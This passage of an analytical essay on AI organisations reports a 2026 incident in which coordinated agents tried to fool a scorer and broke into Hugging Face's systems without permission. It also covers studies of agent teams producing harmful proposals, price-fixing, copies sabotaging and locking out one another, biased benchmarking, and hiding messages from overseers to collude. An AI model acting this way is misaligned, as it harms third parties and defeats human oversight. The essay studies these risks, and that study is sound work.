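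The group could also easily mislead itself, as it did when trying to explain why the agents' computers occasionally restarted. The agents cared because a restart might help them replace a target program. They blamed a shortage of memory until several agents reported restarts without one, then looked for a regular pattern. One agent confidently predicted a wave of restarts that never came, and others quickly pointed out the mistake. Later, another wrong forecast caused agents to hurry their plans. An agent finally built an automatic monitor, which apparently revealed one minor detail about how the restarts worked.

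The group never found a reliable way to fool the scorer. According to both OpenAI and the investigators, the check the agents were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test scored only the flag, not the transcripts. The agents could have earned full marks with the answers they had on the first night, but hundreds of them then spent days on the wrong problem "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI put it.

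A human organisation can make a mistake like this too, but features of the board made it more likely. Almost all the agents ran one model and relied on the same published paper, so their agreement was weak evidence that they had read the situation correctly. The result was a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error at once because they share a model or a situation. The agents also had no feedback, because one that submitted the easy answer and passed could not come back to tell the others. Some of the most elaborate work on the board was an attempt to find out whether the easy answer passed.

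It is therefore hard to tell how much the organisation added. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to tell how hard some of the milestones were, and that they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It would be useful to compare them with the same agents working on the same tasks, with the same total budget but no board, but nobody has published such a comparison. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the group could do serious damage, since agents that couldn't solve their assigned tasks got deep into the company's systems within a day or two. But a lone agent made each of the main breakthroughs in that attack, and the board may have contributed most by spreading them quickly and bringing in more attackers.

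The investigators' evidence may also be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. They could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, as many ran to millions of tokens. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The same model had taken part in the attack. Some findings, such as the number of messages, depend less on its judgement, but it mostly selected which stories of owners, precedents and sacrifices the investigators saw.

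### How serious a warning it was

In a personal post a few days after the investigators' report came out, Cotra wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She called what she found far more severe than any misalignment incident previously made public. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers to get a better score. Compared with that, she wrote, this incident felt like more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover that would start with the agents taking over the AI company.

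Cotra thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside such a company within six months. They might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of how future models were built. The six-month estimate applies only to the first step. Cotra noted that the July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were busy trying to fool the scorer. A later group might hide better, and she was not sure there would be another warning this clear.

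Cotra's "more than 50%" is a judgement that isn't based on any scale. It combines several things, including how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they would go to deceive. These have changed a lot since the earlier cases, and the evidence supports her. But the agents' shared goal did not extend beyond a benchmark, and their leading coordinators disappeared when their runs ended. On the four measures of organisational power, the agents had a great deal of skilled work and some coordination, but their only resources and access were borrowed or stolen. To take over, they would have to keep those resources and that access for months against people who wanted them back.

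OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", and says its models can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It describes the group more modestly than Cotra does, as an "amorphous collective" whose members often got in each other's way. The company puts much of the blame on the evaluation setting, which lacked many of the safeguards that protect its products. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

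There is a good case for scepticism here. OpenAI took an unusually persistent research model, removed safeguards, gave it tasks that were often impossible and ran tens of thousands of copies with large budgets. Very few customers will ever do anything similar. The agents were also trying to pass a test, as their developer had trained them to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) early on that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

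The transcripts contradict part of that early impression, because they show that many agents understood they had no permission to be there and continued anyway. An organisation can cause damage without wanting to, and the fact that the intruders only wanted to pass a test made little difference to Hugging Face. Some of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to the public, though its usual filters for cyberattacks were switched off.

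OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is harder to dismiss, but the remaining risk depends on how many agents a company runs, because only one agent had to start the board. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards cut the chance of an agent starting a board from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Among 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had running on its main internal platform in August, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would start a board. The others would then have to choose whether to join, and in July most of the agents that found the board joined it.

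Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened next. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the events of July 7 to 13. According to OpenAI, agents turned back to the company's internal networks after that and had gained control of part of its research systems by July 19. The investigators did not see the transcripts from those days. They also do not know whether the agents whose runs ended on July 12 would eventually have succeeded, or what those agents would have done once they discovered that there was nothing to fool.

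## Does an organisation of well-behaved agents behave well?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that had already learned to cheat for higher scores, so their misbehaviour as a group is not very surprising. But most companies will build their teams of agents from models that behave well alone. Developers train these models to be honest and refuse harmful requests, then mostly test one agent at a time. If good behaviour carried over from each agent to the team, an owner could also use those tests to predict how an organisation of a million copies would act.

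*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single agent and an AI organisation running the same model handle the same 12 jobs. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1 model. They scored each result on business success and ethics. For written work, the ethics score measures how well the result follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The researchers don't claim to measure ethics more broadly.

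### A consultancy and a software team

In ten of the jobs, a simulated consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these jobs on a real case brought by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers, who pay late fees and keep extending their loans, are often poorer households and people from certain minority communities. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

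The consultancy's agents worked as managers, specialists or interns and emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and had it simulate the discussion, so that role-play alone would not explain any difference between the two setups. AI models from several developers then graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

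On a sample of 74 proposals chosen to cover the whole range of grades, AI graders gave organisations an average of 0.42 for ethics and single agents 0.85. Human raters, who weren't told which system had written a proposal, gave averages of 0.38 and 0.72. They were told to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal exactly, and to give no credit for cautious wording. This makes it unlikely that the AI graders were just rewarding single agents for sounding careful. However, the human raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

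The difference was especially large for the bank. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In one example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and instead suggested ways to improve their finances, while an organisation proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and offering them refinancing that would keep them in debt for longer. It also planned the paperwork the bank would need to defend itself to regulators.

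Single agents refused more often than organisations did, and a refusal usually gets a top ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. Over all ten consultancy jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the original seven-point scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers left out every refusal.

The other two jobs went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders. One was to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection where fake stories tended to be the most popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers made it impossible to meet both the business target and the safety target in either job.

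A program could count the fake articles and the missed sepsis cases, so nobody had to grade these results by judgement. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored about 0.15 lower than single agents on the safety goal in both jobs, and higher on the business goal. Because the two goals conflict, the higher business scores are weak evidence of greater skill. A team that gives less attention to misinformation will get more views even if it is no better at building software.

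### How a rule gets lost

When a manager splits a job, each agent knows only what is in its own instructions. If the manager leaves out a constraint, the agent may never consider it. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to search the web or project the bank's income just did their part. A single agent given the whole request always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

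In one run of the news job, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they were likely to be false. Neither saw the other's work. Of the 50 articles the system recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both figures exceeded the 5% limit in the instructions.

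Probably no agent in this run decided to spread false stories. The ranking would suit a fact-checker, who wants to see the most suspicious articles first, and the coder may have had something like that in mind. Shen and colleagues accept that a failure of competence can cause a failure of alignment, and the difference hardly matters to the people reading the recommendations.

Information also gets lost when no ethical rule is involved. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that was told to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website but couldn't open a page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report the problem, so the agent in charge kept sending similar requests, which failed for the same reason. Both cases are examples of the control loss Williamson described.

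People can also deliberately split up a job to hide its purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other Claude agents. Each agent saw too little of the campaign to recognise it, and Anthropic's monitoring initially missed it too.

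Even when an agent notices a problem, the team may carry on. In the consultancy, colleagues busy with their own tasks often didn't reply to agents that raised ethical concerns, and then left them out of later emails. As a result, the agent writing the proposal heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the request. In other runs, the agents reduced the objection to a caveat by adding a section on legal compliance to a harmful plan that a single agent would have rejected.

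In the software team, agents deferred to each other more often than they ignored each other. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already built a more balanced ranking system, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not check whether the new code contradicted their own.

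### Where the gap closes

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The ethics gap between organisations and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 in the sepsis job. It stayed at 0.14 in the news job because single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount.

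The consultancy's business advantage also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests its earlier advantage came largely from being willing to propose things the single agent would not. A client who wanted a legal way to make more money would have gained much less from hiring the organisation than its first scores implied.

Single agents may also have scored well for safety because they wrote simpler programs, not because they thought harder about the patients. In the sepsis job, 45 of the 50 single agents running Opus 4.5 wrote a simple program that tended to treat every patient. This saves lives but ignores the budget, which the client had also asked them to respect. Teams tried more elaborate methods and found cheaper policies that missed some cases.

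OpenAI's models did not show a consistent gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored poorly against Claude's constitution whether it worked alone or in an organisation. When the researchers graded it against OpenAI's own published rules, they found a gap in only some of the jobs, including the bank's. Agents running GPT-5-mini often failed to write emails in the right format, so the organisation did worse at business than a single agent. It is hard to draw a conclusion from either model, because GPT-4.1's score against Claude's constitution had little room to fall and GPT-5-mini could barely run an organisation.

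The researchers also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different chains of command. The structure made little difference, while the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. In the software jobs, teams of two, four and eight agents running Opus 4.1 all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 for safety, against 0.95 for single agents. Most of that model's loss came from dividing the work, however many agents shared it. With Opus 4.5, safety fell as teams grew from one agent to eight.

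An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the results better. The researchers chose jobs in which profit conflicts with the rules, so the results don't show how often an ordinary team would misbehave.

### Newer models

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the gap persists in 2026 models. The study used five Claude models to compare single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. The sepsis job now had more precise goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program had to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95%, and that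 alone brought the average across all 100 to $1,080, so no program could meet both goals.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis gap | News gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
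| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the job involving patients and the smallest on the news job. A company that tested a Mythos Preview team only on news would have found almost no problem and might have trusted it with patients. On the consultancy jobs, Opus 4.1 again showed a clear gap and Opus 4.7 showed some gaps, while the other models showed smaller ones.

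The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had an AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours.

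This is good evidence that teams missed sepsis cases partly because nobody took charge of the whole program. But the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the comparison can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The explanation is also much weaker for the news job, where the same three behaviours accounted for only about 2 of the 12 points between single agents and teams.

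Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Reviewers had caught many serious mistakes in the Bun translation, but a bug that crashes a program is often visible in a few lines of code, while a missed sepsis case may show up only when someone runs the whole system.

Letting the agents talk to each other helped some models a lot. In the basic team, coders could not message each other or the manager. Adding a group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points that Mythos Preview had lost on the sepsis job and 16 of the 36 that Opus 4.7 had lost, but it did not help Opus 4.6. The largest gap in the table is therefore mostly due to team members having no easy way to raise a concern.

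In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and shared them with every coder. It also made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change anyone's code. With both changes, the sepsis teams did about as well as a single agent that had been told it was responsible for safety. The news teams came within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where the team was still 8 points behind.

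Providing only the document partly tests whether an AI organisation could avoid control loss by giving every agent the same written instructions. The document closed most of the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview but only 7 of the 35 points for Opus 4.6, and it did not make agents more likely to test the finished program. Agents may know what the organisation wants but still assume that another agent will check the result.

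Making every agent feel responsible for everything could cause different problems. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that freely changes other people's work can do damage. In July 2026, agents caused harm by going far beyond what anyone had authorised. A safe organisation needs agents that will report problems outside their task but won't take over whatever they think needs fixing.

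Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), who work outside Anthropic, tested a simpler kind of team in *Delegated Misalignment*. They gave 49 openly harmful requests to models from six developers. Each model first worked alone, then as a lead agent that could pass the work to a subordinate running the same model. The share of requests carried out in full rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14% to 63% for Qwen3-Max. It rose less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell slightly for Kimi K2.5 and from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

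These increases may be overstated. A subordinate counts as fully complying if it does everything the lead agent told it to do, even if the lead agent had already removed the harmful part. This could account for all of Qwen's increase but not all of DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's lead agents passed on the harmful part so often that subordinates must have carried it out for at least 53% of the requests. The lead agents also worked under added pressure, such as a deadline, which could explain some of the rise.

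Claude's result shows how a team can behave better than its members. A harmful request has to get past both the lead agent and the subordinate, so a second agent willing to refuse gives the team another chance to stop it. The consultancy had far more agents that could have objected, but the others could work around any that did.

### Sellers that fix prices and copies that fight

The agents in each team so far shared one goal. In August 2026, Anthropic described two experiments in which agents had separate goals, as they would if they worked for different owners or got conflicting orders from one owner.

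In the first experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the simplest economic model of such a market, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began coordinating almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

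Anthropic treats both cases as collusion, but the evidence is stronger for the agents that could talk. Identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price, though a low one, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were. If they were well above cost, a ban on private messages between agents would do little to protect buyers.

Each seller was doing what its owner had asked, and the owners might have been pleased with the profits. The buyers, who had no agent in the market, lost out. Checking each agent against its owner's instructions would therefore miss the problem, unless the instructions or the model's training ruled out price-fixing.

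Training can make this kind of behaviour more or less common. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to stop other agents from exploiting Claude. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Developers will still want agents that hostile agents can't cheat, so they will have to teach agents to protect themselves without also teaching them to cheat others.

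In its second experiment, Anthropic put three copies of one model on a shared computer and told each to translate the same program into a different programming language. The copies had four hours and, at first, no information about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interrupted each other's work, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own programs to protect them. A person who found two colleagues undoing their work would probably ask why before trying to lock them out. Some agents eventually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed the programs they had used for sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

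With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended when one agent shut out the others, or were still unsettled when time ran out. But in some of the runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating.

Agents can also reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language made the program run fastest and to use that one. One agent tried to choose measures that would subtly favour its own language. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than endless sabotage, but the users who had given the conflicting orders should have made the decision.

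Copies of one system became rivals within hours because they had different instructions, although Wei Dai had expected such copies to share their chief executive's aims. Agents in a large organisation would need a way to find out who can resolve such a conflict before they start fighting.

### What "alignment does not compose" means

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default". A property composes if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Being light enough for a lift doesn't compose, since ten people who could each ride alone may be too heavy together. A few clear cases are enough to show that alignment doesn't compose, so the finding holds even though some models show no gap between individual agents and organisations.

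The finding holds only "by default", so some organisations may behave as well as their members or better. Using a stronger model or dividing responsibility differently sometimes closed the gap. Most of the failures in the consultancy and software experiments look more like neglect or too much deference, so the finding doesn't imply that agents develop bad intentions in a group. These failures could happen even in a team whose members would all have refused the plan if they had seen it in full.

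Developers rarely test whether agents that behave well individually also behave well as a group. In late August, Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models: Vending Bench Arena and a few basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. He also cites a theoretical result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents who each accept correction can still resist it as a group. If that happened in practice, an owner could confirm that every agent would stop when told to and still have trouble stopping the organisation.

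These experiments all compared AI organisations with a single copy of the same model, not with human organisations. That may be a stricter standard than a bank or a hospital meets today. Human companies have done things similar to the consultancy's worst proposals, often while they had lawyers and compliance departments. Replacing such a company's staff with agents might not make its conduct any worse. But the consultancy's agents could write only to the other agents on their contact lists, so an agent that objected could not tell anyone outside the organisation.

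## How would the harm from a misaligned goal grow with the system?

A misaligned agent in a small team can lose a client some money or, as in the sepsis experiments, leave patients untreated. A network of a million such agents might simply do more harm in proportion, which an owner could estimate from tests on small teams. But harm might also grow faster than the number of agents. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

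1. Copies of one model share its flaws, so when one copy makes a harmful choice, many others probably will too.
2. A network multiplies what a flaw can do, because agents can spread it and act on it together.
3. Few agents inside the network will refuse to take part or report the others.
4. Harm therefore grows faster than the number of agents.

The evidence supports each premise only in part, and the conclusion is true of some kinds of harm but not others.

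### How alike the copies are

The copies in Anthropic's experiments that picked the same branch name and flooded the same queue also produced similar creative work. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself.

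Agents also made the same strategic choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does badly if they all do. Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their scores.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and little history of their own. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different experiences and won't all run Claude, but still much less than people in the same situation would. Agents that pick the same title for a story also won't necessarily all join the same crime. The July attack is more direct evidence. Most of the agents on the board joined it, but a few copies of the same model called it unethical and left.

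Using models from several developers may help less than it seems. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that few companies can afford to train leading models and that their training data overlap heavily. They describe a simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents governed eight countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available. But models differ in other ways. In a game about sharing resources, groups of Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time over many generations, while groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60%.

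Good conduct is also correlated across copies. For example, nearly all the groups of Mythos 5 copies that fought over a shared computer reached a truce. A developer that corrects a flaw in a model can update every copy it controls, whereas a ministry has to retrain its officials one by one.

### One in a hundred, a thousand times over

Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of joining a harmful plan. On average ten will join, whether or not their choices are linked. The links determine how far the number can stray from ten. If N agents each join with chance p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

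variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average.

| How agents choose | Average number that join | Standard deviation | Chance that a majority joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 10 | 3 | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰ |
| A shared cause decides one time in ten (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
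| A shared cause always decides (ρ = 1) | 10 | about 100 | 1 in 100 |

The shared cause could be a misleading sentence in everyone's instructions, or a habit from training that appears only in certain situations. Even if it decides the outcome just one time in ten, an event that would otherwise be practically impossible could happen about once in three years in a system that faces such a choice every day.

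Correlation also makes the flaw harder to find. If the copies chose independently, a developer who tested 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one join. If a shared cause always determines what the copies do, all 300 behave alike in any one situation, so testing them all reveals no more than testing one. To have the same 95% chance, the developer would need to test about 300 unrelated situations, and may not think of the one that matters.

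### What the network adds

A flaw can start in one agent and reach the rest through ordinary messages. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million agents, in which one manipulated image triggered instructions that overrode agents' safety training and spread as the agents interacted. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would take about 10 steps to reach a thousand agents and 20 to reach a million.

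Two systems can also amplify each other's behavior, even when neither would do anything strange alone. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million.

However, messages lose information as agents pass them on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% each time. A harmful plan passed from agent to agent could become garbled in the same way, so the control loss that hinders a chief executive would also hinder agents that conspire. Newer models probably lose less information than GPT-3.5 did, and agents that share one written plan can avoid most of the loss.

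A flaw in the model itself is present in every copy from the start, so it doesn't have to spread. A short message may then be enough to trigger it. The request for help that started the July message board attracted so many agents partly because they already shared a habit of persisting with impossible tasks.

Agents can also learn to resist bad information. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice contradictions between the reports. As the liar lied more often, agents running Sonnet models fell to 62% accuracy, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A network of agents like Mythos 5 would be harder to mislead through a single bad source, but this resistance would help little if most of the sources shared the same flaw.

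### Who would object?

Human organisations have some protection against bad orders because the people who carry them out can object. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that much of what restrains governments and companies isn't written in law. Employees refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and soldiers will rarely fire on their own civilians. Leaders avoid some abuses because they expect somebody to talk. Fisher fears that automation will remove these checks before anyone has designed replacements.

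Refusal survives automation best, since developers train models to turn down harmful requests. But if copies react alike, nearly all of them will refuse a given order or nearly all will carry it out. An owner who controls the training could also remove the refusals. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre and reported an apparent American attack as a false alarm. Fisher uses him as an example of human refusal, wrongly saying that he declined to launch nuclear weapons at the United States. Petrov's decision required judging evidence rather than defying a superior, so an AI system might do as well as he did, or better.

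Resignation loses most of its power to restrain an organization when AI agents do the work. When a person quits, the employer loses their skill and knowledge and has to find someone else willing to do the job, but if an agent stops, the owner can start another copy.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on whether people or agents decide independently. If 1,000 employees know about a crime and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If 1,000 AI copies all make the same decision, with a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is 99%. The same arithmetic applies to joining a harmful plan, but in this case correlation helps the conspirators by making a leak less likely. Agents also need someone to tell. Companies could give them a reporting channel and train them to use it, which might make them more likely to report than frightened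 employees. In July, only a handful of agents considered telling a human, and none did.

Checks by rival institutions depend less on anyone's conscience. A court, an audit office or a competitor can expose wrongdoing because finding fault is its job or benefits it. These checks could survive automation if the rivals keep separate owners and sources of information. An audit office that runs the same model as the department it audits may overlook the same mistakes.

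Wei Dai expected copies to lack the private interests that human employees have. Those interests also make employees fear prosecution or worry about what their families would think, so an organisation without them would avoid the problems they cause but lose a check on abuse. That check is easy to overrate, though. The officials Weber described kept working for an occupying enemy, and Fisher acknowledges that soldiers commit many abuses despite their scruples.

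### When harm outgrows headcount

Linking agents' choices can make extreme losses more likely without raising the average loss. Suppose an owner has 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving and costing the owner $1,000. The average loss is $10,000 whether or not the choices are linked. The owner loses about that much each time if the agents choose independently, but if one shared cause determines all their choices, the owner usually loses nothing and loses $1 million 1% of the time.

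When a harmful plan needs a minimum number of participants, a shared cause linking the agents raises the average harm. If it takes 500 agents to overwhelm a company's defences, independent agents will practically never manage it, while agents governed by one shared cause will manage it 1% of the time.

Growth can create the same danger even when agents choose independently. In a system of a million such agents, about 10,000 will join, so a plan that needs 500 will always have enough participants. Independent choices still protect against plans that need a majority and plans that the other 990,000 agents would notice and stop. In a very large system, the third premise therefore matters more than the first, because a small share of the agents is enough if the rest ignore what is going on.

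Other harms grow more slowly than the number of agents. For example, a thousand agents leaking the same secret do little more damage than one. Copies can also spoil a plan if they all make the same mistake, as hundreds did in July when they misjudged the scorer.

The conclusion is therefore strongest for harms that occur only above a threshold, such as taking over a computer network. It is inferred from arithmetic, since the AI consultancies whose ethics researchers measured had at most 16 agents.

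### Would different AI systems collude?

If sameness causes much of the danger, an owner could build the system from different models with opposing jobs. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that people could safely use highly capable AI systems they didn't trust by having the systems check each other. In his design, some models compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report back.

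The usual objection is that the systems would collude against the people. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers can choose:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some defect | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
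| Any system can message any other | Messages pass through a few fixed channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

He thinks there are already good engineering reasons to choose the second column, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. The critics are effective because any one of them can expose a deception. If ten critics each have an independent 30% chance of noticing it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If all ten are copies that notice the same things, the chance stays at 30%.

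Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and warn that it could defeat safety methods that rely on one system checking another. Agents might collude without being told to, because they learn that it benefits them. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose 9% in markets with more than one station and 28% in markets with exactly two. The larger rise with two sellers fits Drexler's claim that collusion is easier among fewer participants.

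Limiting messages between agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid information in ordinary-looking text and an equally capable overseer failed to detect it. Stronger models did this more often. Similar agents may not need messages to cooperate, because an agent that expects its copies to reason as it does might conclude that if it cooperates, they will too. This could prevent fights between copies, but it could also help them cooperate against their owner.

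According to the survey, most research on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings. The July incident has since provided a more complex case, but it is weak evidence against Drexler's design because nearly all the agents ran one model, they shared a message board for days, and the attack didn't need everyone's support. The large number of agents was the only feature that fit the second column of his table.

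Very capable systems would be a harder test, and it's unclear what they would do. If they could all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, they might find a way to cooperate that their designers hadn't foreseen. But systems with different aims would also have conflicts with each other, and while people still control the computers, some systems might gain more by siding with people.

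Drexler makes a good case that designers can make collusion difficult, but companies may not want to pay for it. One model is simpler to run than five, and a shared message board is convenient. The efficiencies Wei Dai described come from similarity and unrestricted communication, which Drexler wants to avoid.

### A flaw nobody chose, or a system loyal to a few

The harmful goal discussed so far is an accident. The developer didn't intend it, and the owner has good reason to correct it once they find out. A system that perfectly obeys a small group poses a different danger. If a general orders a network of agents to help overthrow the government and it complies, the network is not misaligned with the general.

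Better alignment reduces the danger from misaligned goals but can increase the danger of concentrated power. Fisher calls alignment work important, but says that if it succeeds before anyone can hold leaders to account, power will be more likely to end up in a few hands. A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out orders. AI could give a ruler both loyalty and ability. Fisher argues that tyrants now have to choose loyal followers over able ones, because many of the most able people refuse to serve them.

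Secret loyalty falls between these cases. Suppose someone inside an AI company trains a model to favour them and hides this from the company and its customers. The model is aligned with that person but misaligned with almost everyone else who uses it. Every copy would have the same loyalty, and testers would have trouble finding it if the copies behaved normally until that person needed them. Unlike the owner of an accidentally flawed system, the tamperer would also try to stop anyone from correcting it.

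The two dangers can also combine. Someone who wants AI to help them seize power has to give it extensive access and remove the officials who might object. If the system then turns out to have aims of its own, fewer people will be left to stop it.

The remedies differ as well. Training models to refuse illegal orders helps against a ruthless user, but not against an owner who can retrain them. To guard against the owner, someone else has to be able to inspect the training and see what the system is doing.

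### Are corporations and states already misaligned?

Some people think a misaligned AI network would be a familiar danger, one more powerful institution to regulate. Corporations and states can already outthink any individual, may outlive their members by centuries, and often pursue aims that conflict with everyone else's. States have enslaved and killed millions of people. Drexler calls human organisations "today's superhuman entities".

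The comparison shows that an organisation can do great harm without a single mind behind it, and that people can sometimes restrain it. Standard Oil came to control 90% of American oil refineries, and critics mocked Pennsylvania's lawmakers as "the Standard Oil legislature". The government eventually used antitrust law to break the company up.

Much of this restraint depends on organisations being made of people. Standard Oil couldn't copy its best managers, and it had to work through employees who could quit or testify. An AI organisation could grow as fast as its owner could find computers, and could improve all its workers with one update. It might also move faster than the institutions meant to correct it. Fisher calculates that if AI made society move ten times as fast, a president's four-year term would be like 40 years at today's pace.

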